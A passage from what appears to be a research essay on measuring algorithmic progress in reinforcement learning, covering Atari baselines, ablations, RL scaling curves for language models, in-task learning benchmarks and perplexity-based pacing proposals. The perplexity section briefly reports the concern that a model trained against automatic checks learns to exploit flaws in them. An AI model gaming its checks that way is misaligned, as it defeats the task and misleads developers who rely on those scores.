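|---|---|---|---|
| Updates per agent step | 0.25 | 1 | 8 |
| Rewards added up in each training target | 3 steps | 20 steps | 3 steps |
| Steps before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 | 20,000 |
| Games won against SimPLe | – | 17 of 26 | 13 of 26 |

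After 100,000 steps, DER's median score was about 25% higher than SimPLe's. OTR beat Kaiser and colleagues' tuned Rainbow on all 26 games. On Freeway, where SimPLe had shown its greatest advantage, OTR scored 25 points and SimPLe scored 16.7. OTR trained in less than a day on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

Kielak found the same pattern with a second method, episodic backward update, which replays whole episodes from end to start so that rewards spread back faster. In its designers' results, it outperformed DQN on 20 of the 25 games Kielak used. When DQN updated at every step, the new method outperformed it on only 14.

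The extra updates cannot be the whole explanation for the more than tenfold gain that Dorner attributes to this retuning. DER makes one eighth as many updates as OTR, and Agarwal and colleagues' 100 runs suggest that it is the better agent. DER's longer training targets and earlier start may have made up for the difference. (Their version of DER added up rewards over ten steps instead of 20.)

Old baselines can also be weak because they use older training methods. Agarwal and colleagues compared C51 with a version of DQN that uses Adam, a newer method for adjusting the network's weights. Researchers had regarded C51 as much better than DQN, but the two agents' confidence intervals overlapped considerably on full-budget Atari. Part of the measured progress since the original DQN may therefore come from better general-purpose tools for training networks.

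### Whether retuning counts as progress

There are good arguments for counting it. After 2019, anyone with a copy of Rainbow could reach the same score with a fraction of the samples, because someone had discovered better settings. There is also a precedent in research on language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) counts the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule as an algorithmic improvement, even though it changed only how developers divide computing power between a larger model and more training text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the rule was worth a 3.7-fold gain at the scale of 2023.

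The main argument against counting this gain as algorithmic progress is that it used more computing power. OTR uses 32 times the computation per sample. At that rate, an agent that needs a tenth of the samples still uses 3.2 times as much computation in total, so it trades computation for data rather than showing progress at a fixed amount of computing power. The gain is also hard to repeat. Dorner expects diminishing returns from tuning and notes that good settings, unlike insights, often do not carry over to new problems.

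Which argument matters more depends on the purpose of the estimate. Someone who wants to know how much practice a robot will need next year should count every saving in samples, whatever its source. Someone who wants to extrapolate a trend should treat the retuning as a single jump, because fitting a line through it means assuming that more such jumps will come. Someone who wants to measure the value of new ideas should give the old algorithm the best settings known today, including more updates if the new algorithm uses more, and date the result to the algorithm's original publication. This would date the gain from retuning Rainbow to 2017 instead of 2019 and make progress after 2017 look slower.

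### Which component produced the gain

Most new agents combine several changes. An ablation study removes one component at a time and measures how much performance drops.

*Rainbow* contains the best-known example. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues added six improvements to DQN, then tested the agent on all 57 Atari games with each improvement removed in turn. The two that mattered most were prioritized replay, which draws samples with large prediction errors more often, and multi-step learning, which adds up the rewards of several steps before relying on an estimated value. The full agent did better than either version that lacked one of them on 53 of the 57 games.

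Rainbow without distributional learning did as well as the full agent for the first 40 million frames and fell behind only later. The full agent needed only 7 million frames to match DQN's final score, so distributional learning does not explain that 28.6-fold gain, at least in this combination. A history of record scores would suggest that it does, because the distributional agent C51 came out shortly before Rainbow.

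Removing double Q-learning, which uses a second network to correct overestimated values, made little difference to the median. The team suspected that Rainbow's distributional component was already limiting overestimation, because it could only represent values between −10 and 10. In *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (2022), by contrast, double Q-learning and prioritized replay both helped a different agent learn to control a simulated humanoid.

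This example shows a general weakness of ablations. If two components solve the same problem, removing either one changes nothing, so both appear useless. If a researcher instead adds them to a basic agent one after the other, the first appears to produce the whole gain. Only testing every combination can resolve this, and six components have 64 combinations. The *Rainbow* study tested the full agent and six reduced ones.

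*Revisiting Rainbow* (2020), by Obando Ceron and Castro, tested components by adding them to DQN and removing them from Rainbow. The most helpful component depended on the task and the agent. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, DQN benefited most from distributional learning and noisy networks, while Rainbow relied most on multi-step learning and noisy networks. A Cartpole run took ten minutes, compared with five days for an Atari game. Small tasks therefore make it practical to test many combinations, but the results may not hold for Atari.

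In more recent agents, the size and design of the network matter a great deal. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tests BTR, an agent that can be trained on a desktop computer, by removing its components one at a time on five Atari games. The largest effect came from the Impala network, a deeper design from 2018, which raised the interquartile mean by 142%. But Rainbow with the same network scored 6.3, against 7.7 for BTR, so the other components helped too. Four seeds are enough to identify the largest effect but not to rank the small ones reliably.

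BBF's lead over SR-SPR does not come from extra updates, but it is still unclear how much of it, if any, comes from network size. A fair test of BBF's algorithm would give SR-SPR a network of the same size.

### A design from language models

The most thorough attempt to divide credit this way comes from outside reinforcement learning. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used published results for 230 models to estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested this figure by training old and new designs.

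They measured each change by its compute-equivalent gain, f(C). If the old algorithm reaches some level of performance with computation C, the new one reaches it with C / f(C). The gain can change with C, so an improvement may be worth more at one scale than at another.

First, they reverted individual components of a small model to older versions and measured the computation needed to reach a fixed target. Most of the newer versions cut that computation by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the oldest design, but the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Adding up the gains from separate papers would therefore have overstated progress by almost half, at 4.4 doublings instead of 3.0.

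Next, they trained three designs at many sizes, using the same procedure to tune the learning rate. These were a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the older standard design for text, and an early and a modern version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The modern transformer was more efficient than the early one by about the same factor at every size, but its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one.

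The combined gain is 3,360-fold when extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023. The Chinchilla rule and the move from LSTMs to transformers account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale. At small scales, the combined gain from all the innovations is less than 100-fold, including estimates from other papers.

If gains depend on scale, so does the rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of one modern type of transformer trained with more computing power each year. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, a growth rate of zero. Only the reference algorithm differs between the two comparisons.

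The extrapolation is a weak point because the largest model they trained had only 29 million weights. Even when they varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25% in either direction, though, the two main innovations still accounted for most of the gain. A better-tuned LSTM could also narrow the gap. As they mention, researchers long considered one simple training method unsuitable for transformers, until a 2025 study found that the right settings removed most of its disadvantage.

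A similar study of reinforcement learning would measure samples instead of computation. If an old algorithm reaches a given score with D samples and a new one reaches it with D / g(D), then g(D) is the sample-equivalent gain. Rainbow's ablation suggests that g can depend on scale, since distributional learning had no measurable benefit below 40 million frames but clearly helped above that. Korkmaz's finding that distributional algorithms do poorly on Atari 100k is consistent with this.

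Such a study would take a lot of computing but would be possible. Testing all 64 combinations of Rainbow's components on Atari 100k, with ten runs on each of 26 games, would take 16,640 runs. Agarwal and colleagues carried out 18,200, which took between 2,400 and 3,600 GPU-days. Repeating the work at larger sample budgets would be harder, because five runs on each of more than 50 games at 200 million frames take over 1,000 GPU-days for just one algorithm.

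### A checklist for a claimed gain

1. **Runs:** Look for at least five runs per task, and preferably ten, with a confidence interval for the difference between the two algorithms.
2. **Scoring:** Make sure that both results use the same kind of score. The best of several evaluations is not comparable with a final score.
3. **Selection:** Find out how many algorithms or settings the winner was chosen from, and look for a rerun with new seeds.
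4. **Baseline:** Check that the older algorithm received as much tuning as the new one, in the same code and the same version of the environment.
5. **Computation:** Compare updates per sample, network size and total computation as well as samples.
6. **Components:** Look for tests that remove components both separately and together. Do not multiply gains from different papers.
7. **Scale:** Check whether the gain holds at more than one score threshold and sample budget, and always name the reference algorithm.

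## Measuring progress when language models are trained by reinforcement learning

An Atari agent starts with random weights, so it learns everything from its samples. A large language model has already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning begins, through a stage called pretraining. In this stage, developers train it to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in trillions of tokens of text. They then use reinforcement learning to train the resulting model, called the base model, to solve maths problems, write programs or carry out long tasks.

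*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup. The model receives a maths problem and writes out its reasoning and an answer, using up to about 14,000 tokens. A program then gives a reward of +1 if the answer matches the known solution and −1 if it doesn't. For programming tasks, the program runs tests on the code instead. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and training makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is −0.5, so each success counts +1.5 and each failure −0.5 before rescaling. If all 16 succeed or all fail, no attempt differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

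A sample could then be one token or one whole attempt. The attempt is the more natural unit, because the reward arrives only at the end. One pass through the study's roughly 52,000 training problems produces about 830,000 attempts and takes about 1,500 GPU-hours, or hours of work by one graphics processor. Attempts vary in length, however, and without a limit they can become much longer as training goes on. Khatri and colleagues plot performance against GPU-hours instead. "Samples to a threshold" becomes the number of attempts, or the amount of computing power, needed to raise the pass rate on new problems to a chosen level. (The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed.)

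### The starting model

Measured sample efficiency depends heavily on the base model. A model that already scores above the threshold before training needs no samples, so its sample efficiency would be infinite.

Khatri and colleagues' runs show how large the effect can be. They used the same training method on a model with 8 billion weights and on a much larger one, Llama-4 Scout. Scout overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the computing power for reinforcement learning. Improvements in algorithms would take about 28 months to produce the same sixfold gain, or 2.6 doublings, if efficiency doubled every 11 months, as Dorner estimated for Atari.

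*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with lower prediction error on text after pretraining did better in reinforcement learning, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99. The correlation grew stronger as the models received more reinforcement learning, so longer training did not remove the effect of the base model.

Counting only reinforcement learning also leaves out most of the computing power used in training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from 2025, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the computing power for its pretraining. If a developer uses more computing power for pretraining and the model then needs fewer attempts during reinforcement learning, measured sample efficiency will rise because of the extra pretraining.

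To measure progress fairly, researchers would therefore need to train every algorithm from the same base model. Khatri and colleagues did this for their own method and four published ones, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and MiniMax. But all five methods date from a short period, so the comparison cannot show a long-term trend like Dorner's.

### Higher ceilings and faster learning

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including a single run of 100,000. They first tested design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best ones into a method called ScaleRL. They then reversed these choices one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

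They fitted each run with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited computing power. C_mid is the number of GPU-hours at which the pass rate is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A better method can raise A, or it can approach the same A sooner through a lower C_mid or a higher B.

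Longer attempts, larger batches and a larger model all raised the ceiling. A change in scheduling mostly saved time. Under the older schedule, the chips that generate attempts and the chips that update the model take turns waiting for each other. When both ran continuously instead, the model reached nearly the same ceiling much sooner. Part of that gain comes from less idle time, so it is a gain per GPU-hour but not necessarily per attempt.

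The credit a design choice receives for raising the ceiling can depend on whether researchers add it to a weak method or remove it from a strong one, as with Rainbow's components. Calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version. Removing this change from the finished ScaleRL made little difference on the 8-billion-weight model, because the other components had made training more stable. When Khatri and colleagues reversed each of ScaleRL's choices in turn, almost all the ceilings stayed within 0.02 of each other, and the versions differed mainly in speed.

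### Reading two curves

Two of the fitted runs differ only in the maximum length of an attempt. Raising the limit from about 14,000 tokens to about 32,000 changes A from 0.610 to 0.645, B from 1.92 to 1.89 and C_mid from 2,542 to 11,272. The run with the higher limit needs more than four times as much computing power to make half of its gain, but its ceiling is 3.5 percentage points higher.

The table fills in both curves, assuming a starting pass rate of 30%.

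| GPU-hours | Pass rate, short attempts | Pass rate, long attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 54.4% | 36.1% |
| 10,000 | 58.9% | 45.3% |
| 20,000 | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| 50,000 | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Unlimited | 61.0% | 64.5% |

The curves cross at about 35,000 GPU-hours, or at about 40,000 if the starting pass rate is 20% and about 28,000 if it is 40%. A researcher who stopped both runs at 10,000 GPU-hours would have chosen the short attempts, which were far ahead at that point.

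The efficiency ratio between the two methods changes with the pass-rate threshold. Reaching 55% takes 5,300 GPU-hours with short attempts and 18,800 with long ones, a ratio of 3.5 in favor of short attempts. At 60%, the figures are 14,900 and 30,800 GPU-hours, and the ratio falls to about 2. Long attempts reach 62% after 43,400 GPU-hours, while short attempts never reach it.

A small error in the estimated ceiling can greatly change the estimated compute needed to reach a threshold just below it. Khatri and colleagues estimated a margin of error of 0.02 for the ceiling, A, from three repeats of ScaleRL. If the true ceiling for short attempts were 0.63 instead of 0.61, the model would reach 60% after 8,400 GPU-hours instead of 14,900. If it were 0.59, the model would never reach 60%. A record of progress should therefore use thresholds well below the ceiling of every method in the comparison,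 and report the ceilings separately.

### How far the curves can be trusted

Researchers have to estimate the ceiling before the run reaches it, and the estimate depends on which curve they fit. Khatri and colleagues fitted the first half of their 100,000-GPU-hour run with the S-shaped curve and got a ceiling of 0.645, close to where the run levelled off. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 on the same data. When they left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead of the first 1,500, the power law's estimate fell to 0.74, while the S-curve's did not change.

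This supports the S-curve for long, stable runs. Short runs are less informative because the flattening that shows the ceiling comes late. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* therefore uses a straight line against the logarithm of computing power, and fits the S-curve only to its smallest models, with 20 million weights, which had enough data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the two shapes. Both fitted the observed data with an average R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) above 0.99. Forecasts in maths were reliable up to about twice the computing power, but those in programming and planning were less reliable.

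Most of the successful forecasts by Khatri and colleagues also covered a doubling of compute, from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours or from 50,000 to 100,000. The longest extrapolation, for Scout, went from 16,000 to 45,000. The ceilings estimated from their 4,000 GPU-hour tests are less certain because the early baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so some of the apparent differences in ceiling may be differences in stability.

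### How much information a reward carries

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning gives language models very little information for the computing power it uses.

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token and is then given the actual one. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equal odds. Some tokens are much more common than others, which lowers the figure to about 11 bits. Once the model has learned to use the context, the next token provides less new information, and Ord estimates that it provides about 3 bits for most of the training. As a check, Ord assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² weights, which can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about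 10¹³ tokens. Dividing the storage by the number of tokens also gives about 3 bits per token.

In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns at most one bit from a whole attempt. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For tasks that take a million tokens, it is 3 million times less. Ord summarizes the range as 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less.

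Even one bit is the best case, because a reward carries little information if the model could have predicted it. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in a pass-or-fail reward is

H(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

while seeing the right answer conveys −log₂(p) bits. The table compares the two for a question whose answer is a single token.

| Chance of answering correctly | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from "right" or "wrong" |
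|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Another reason the starting model matters so much is that a weak model almost always fails and learns almost nothing from its failures. With 16 attempts at a problem and a 1% chance of success on each, all 16 fail 85% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the group. A base model that succeeds half the time learns far more from each attempt with the same algorithm. The choice of problems matters for the same reason. ScaleRL permanently drops a problem once the model solves it in at least 90% of attempts.

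Ord notes several limits to the argument. The figures are upper bounds, and a model may absorb only part of the information in its pretraining text. Partial credit could provide more than one bit per attempt, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. The bits also differ in value, because information about whether a solution works is always relevant to the task, while much of pretraining goes into predicting the exact wording of text such as hasty online comments.

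The ScaleRL runs suggest that the difference in value is large. The average reward rose quickly during the first pass through the problems, even though the 830,000 attempts in that pass can provide at most 830,000 bits of reward, about 100 kilobytes. That was enough information to make the model much better at using what it already knew, though too little to teach it mathematics from nothing. The number of bits per token is therefore a poor predictor of how much a model's score will rise.

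Ord attributes the success of reinforcement learning to the deep but narrow skills it produces. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically chose, while reinforcement learning improves performance on the tasks developers select. If so, progress on the selected benchmarks will overstate progress elsewhere. Dorner's record of popular benchmarks has a similar bias.

Ord's related essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses benchmark results instead of information theory. It compares how much OpenAI's reasoning models improve with more reinforcement learning and with more computing power per answer. Matching the gain from 100 times as much computing power per answer typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, or twice as many factors of ten. A forum version, *How well does RL scale*, applies this ratio to the steps between generations of GPT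 models, each of which used about 100 times as much pretraining as the last. Other estimates equate such a step with 1,000 times as much computing power per answer, so matching it would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Ord arrived at the millionfold figure by extrapolating from two models, o1 and o3, and multiplying several rough estimates. The figure also describes how much a given method gains from more computing power, not how fast methods improve. New methods could steadily cut the amount of training needed even if returns to scale are poor.

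### Learning during a task

Language models can also improve while they work, without changing their weights, by keeping what they have learned in notes, files, or the text of the session so far. This is closer to Dorner's question than a training run is, because it concerns how much an agent gains from its own experience. Two benchmarks from July 2026 appear to have produced opposite results on this.

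*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, contains 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, office work, formal mathematics and games. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests at any time and submit its work to a separate judge, which scores the work against hidden criteria and returns feedback. Five models attempted every task three times, for a total of about 38,000 hours.

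For each model, the average score over all tasks closely followed

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β sets the steepness. This is the ScaleRL curve with a starting score of zero and hours of work in place of GPU-hours. The average R² was 0.998, and curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point on a 100-point scale. The smooth shape appears only in averages over many tasks. On a single task, scores often stay flat for hours and then jump. Other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, so the fit is weak evidence for ByteDance's theory of why learning takes this form.

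The benchmark's best-known result is that learning speed doubles about every three months. To reduce the effect of prior knowledge, ByteDance Seed chose 18 tasks on which the models started with similar scores, and measured how much each model improved within two hours. The models came out between September 2025 and May 2026, and eight months at that rate is only 2.7 doublings, or about a sixfold gain.

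This doubling time cannot be compared directly with Dorner's, because it measures points gained in a fixed time, not the experience needed to reach a fixed score. Early in an S-curve, the score grows roughly as t^β. If the score at two hours doubles, a given score is reached in half the time when β is 1, but in a quarter of the time when β is 0.5. A time limit also favors models that write faster, since they can try more things in two hours even if they learn no more from each. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, avoids this problem by comparing the number of actions an agent takes with the number people need.

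Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested whether models improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game. Models played the same opening section 10 or 30 times. They had the rulebook, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of the games would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an expert player reached. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but only because they played better from the start.

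The models repeated the same mistakes. A player who takes "fatigue" loses cards, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert took about 0.6 fatigue per round, compared with 2.1 for the two leading models and 3.5 for random play. The choice of deck can double the highest possible score, but the models tried few of the 32 basic deck types. Even a guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a later, more detailed guide helped more.

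### Why the two results differ

The models cannot explain the difference, since both teams tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The tests reward different kinds of improvement.

EdgeBench records the agent's best score so far, so the recorded score can never fall. The agent usually works on one program, proof or model for 12 hours, so each improvement stays in its files. In one run on a gravitational-wave problem, GPT-5.5 raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 of its 224 submissions improved the best score by at least 0.1 points. Many failed attempts did no harm beyond taking up time. Keeping the luckiest attempt doesn't fully explain the gains, because agents did better with continuous experience than with independent restarts.

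Every playthrough of Earthborne Rangers starts over, so a good result in the fifth game helps in the sixth only if the agent has worked out why it succeeded, written that down, and acts on the note. The agent also has to discover which objectives count, whereas EdgeBench's judge gives feedback on each submission. Most EdgeBench tasks are also closer to the programming and mathematics that developers use in reinforcement learning. Together, the results suggest that models in mid-2026 could improve a piece of work over many hours but were poor at using experience to play an unfamiliar game better.

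Later models have done better at the game. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's running record, describes a large jump with GPT-6 Astra, which had found a card that bypasses much of the game, including managing fatigue and travel. The best human player in Epoch AI's baseline study used the same card, so the strategy was legitimate, but one such discovery is little evidence about learning in general. Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September 2026. Without it, frontier models now score above the median human on average and sometimes match the best.

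A model can score high because it plays well from the start, so Epoch AI also measures learning separately. It compares runs of ten playthroughs with runs of two, taking the better of the last two scores from each run. In July, the difference was indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

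These gains are evidence of learning, but they are about as large as the effect of changing one setting, which determines how long a session can get before the system replaces the earlier text with a summary. Changing this setting moved GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or 2.8 objectives, and Claude Fable 5's by 11.9 points in the opposite direction. To measure a trend in learning ability, researchers would have to hold the setting fixed or find the best value for each model.

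### Perplexity as a yardstick

If the base model explains so much, it is worth measuring directly. The usual measure is perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of four means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, where lower is better.

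*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements and proposes that developers use perplexity to compare models and agree on safety limits. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards prediction as the main source of a model's intelligence, which other techniques mostly harness. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Ord had written in October 2025 that progress from scaling up pretraining had nearly stopped. If base models are now improving this quickly, part of any recent gain in reinforcement learning probably comes from starting with better base models.

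Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese commentary *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) lists the figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from an index that Anthropic uses internally.

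| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher. o3 has about the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

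Kaplan also warns that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. A model that learns from an automatic check may learn to exploit flaws in the check instead of doing the task. Developers could also game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover explain that a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives some real text a probability of zero, but could still be highly capable. They still support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits. They note that Pachocki's own list of the proposal's weaknesses includes its failure to cover advances after pretraining.

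For measuring progress in reinforcement learning, this blind spot is useful. Because loss describes only the base model, researchers can hold it fixed and see how much the finished models still improve. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, did this in November 2026 for 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The fitted equation was

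capability = a + b · (log-perplexity of the base model) + c · (release date)

where capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The coefficient c came to 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of that pace remained with the base model's perplexity held fixed. The interval for this share is 35% to 75%.

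Ivanov's method removes much of the confounding by the starting model, but the 52% is not all algorithmic progress. Later models may have had more reinforcement learning, better training problems or more computing power for each answer, and the estimated effect of release date includes all of these. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in computing power for reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 alone. To isolate the effect of better methods, the equation would also need to include the amount of reinforcement learning each model received, which developers seldom publish.

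## Counting the research that went in

Estimating the returns to research requires two growth rates, one for efficiency and one for the effort behind it. Because only growth matters, a measure of effort can be much too low or too high without biasing the estimate, as long as it is off by the same factor every year. If a tenth of all reinforcement learning researchers worked on sample efficiency in both 2015 and 2019, counting the whole field still gives the right growth rate between those years. But if the share doubled in that time, the count misses a doubling of effort, and the returns look higher than they were.

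| Input measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unique authors | Everyone who published on a subject | How much time each person spent, and unpublished work in companies |
| Papers | The larger contribution of people who publish more | Differences in quality, and changes in publishing habits |
| Research staff | Full-time effort, including people who never publish | Ideas from outside the organizations in the count |
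| Spending | People and equipment in a single figure | Changes in wages and prices |
| Patents | Inventions that someone wanted to protect | Changes in patent law |
| Experiment computing power | How many experiments researchers can run, and how large | The quality of the ideas behind the experiments |
| AI labour | Work by AI agents | How much human work it replaces |

### How a count goes wrong

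The best-known estimate for reinforcement learning is in *Estimating Idea Production*, an Epoch AI survey of methods by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024). They consider the choice of input measure largely unsolved.

The most basic error is to leave out contributions to progress, such as spillovers, which are advances from neighbouring fields. The Adam method for adjusting a network's weights, which may explain part of the progress since the original DQN, came from general machine learning, and the transformers in recent Atari agents came from work on language. A count of reinforcement learning authors includes the inventors of these methods only if they also published on reinforcement learning. Leaving them out could bias the estimated returns in either direction. For example, if effort grew more slowly in the neighbouring fields than in reinforcement learning, the count exaggerates the growth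 in total effort and makes the returns look too low.

A count can also be too narrow or too broad. For chess programs, Erdil and colleagues note that one could count either the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. The choice matters most in a new field, because a narrow count starts from a lower base and can grow much faster.

Spending can overstate growth in research because, when a field already employs many of the people who can do the work, extra money partly goes into higher wages. Bloom and colleagues corrected for this in their study of the United States economy by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. But a graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015, and a field's next hire may be less productive than its average current worker.

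For some technologies, Bloom and colleagues could not find a suitable measure of research input. They had a long series for the price of light, but research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all helped lower that price. They did not know how to add up the relevant effort, so they dropped the case.

Rapid progress can also increase research effort, as well as result from it, because people move into a field that looks promising. Economists usually deal with this by looking for a variable that changes the amount of research but has no other effect on progress. Erdil and colleagues could not find such a variable for the chess program Stockfish, even though it has some of the best data on software progress.

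### The author count for reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Erdil and colleagues counted authors in OpenAlex, a free database that tags research papers with subjects, called "concepts". They counted each author once across all papers tagged "reinforcement learning" (C97541855). They did the same for three other kinds of software, using other concepts.

The growth of each count can be calculated from their published figures. Their simplest estimate of returns is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the number of authors, so multiplying this estimate by the doubling time of efficiency gives the doubling time of the number of authors. For reinforcement learning, the number of authors doubles about every 18 months (1.66 × 11 months).

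| Field | Concepts a paper must have | Period | Efficiency doubles every | Authors double every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Computer vision and deep learning | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months |
| Solvers for logic problems | Boolean satisfiability problem | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8.3 years |
| Linear programming | Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years |

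An 18-month doubling time means that the number of reinforcement learning authors grew by 58% a year, or about sixfold from 2015 to 2019.

The computer vision count requires a second concept, deep learning, which was still a small subject in 2012. The count doubled every 13 months for ten years, an almost 600-fold increase, and much of that must reflect computer vision researchers switching to deep learning. The reinforcement learning count has no such requirement, although Dorner's efficiency data cover only deep reinforcement learning. Adding a deep learning requirement would probably make the count grow faster and the returns look lower.

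An even narrower count would include only authors who work on sample efficiency. Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 people published on reinforcement learning in 2015 and 100 of them worked on sample efficiency. At the growth rate in the table, the 3,000 become about 18,600 by 2019. If the 100 became 1,600 over the same period, the narrow count would have doubled four times and the broad one 2.6 times. Sample efficiency doubled 4.4 times in those four years, so the narrow count would lower the estimated returns from 1.7 to 1.1.

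Neither count is accurate. The broad count includes people who apply existing algorithms to traffic lights or trading without trying to improve them. If their share grew as the field became popular, the effort to improve algorithms grew more slowly than the count. The narrow count leaves out people who improved sample efficiency while working on something else. For example, the paper that brought double Q-learning to Atari was about overestimated values, so a search for "sample efficiency" might not find it. The phrase also became more fashionable after 2018, so a search for it would count some researchers as new when they had only changed how they described their work.

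Both counts give a student who ran one experiment for one paper the same weight as someone who worked on the subject all year. If teams grow and each member does less, the number of authors rises faster than the amount of work.

Both also leave out computing power. The largest Atari runs, measured in frames, doubled about every seven months between 2015 and 2020. Suppose that computing power for experiments, K, grew as fast as that, that labour, L, grew as fast as the author count, and that total research input is

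I = √(L · K)

Input then doubles every 10 months instead of every 18, which would lower the estimated returns from 1.7 to 0.9. The equal weights are arbitrary, and the largest runs are a poor guide to what a typical researcher could afford. But the result shows that leaving out computing power can change the estimate as much as choosing the wrong group of authors.

### Can the data choose the measure?

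Researchers could test an input measure by checking whether progress speeds up when the input rises, but this takes a long series of efficiency measurements. Erdil and colleagues had 255 for Stockfish. As the input, they used the number of tests completed per day on the project's shared testing platform, where each test is a match of many games between two versions of the program. This is close to a direct measure of the computing power used for experiments. A model in which the tests affect progress fitted the data significantly better than one in which they do not (p = 0.004).

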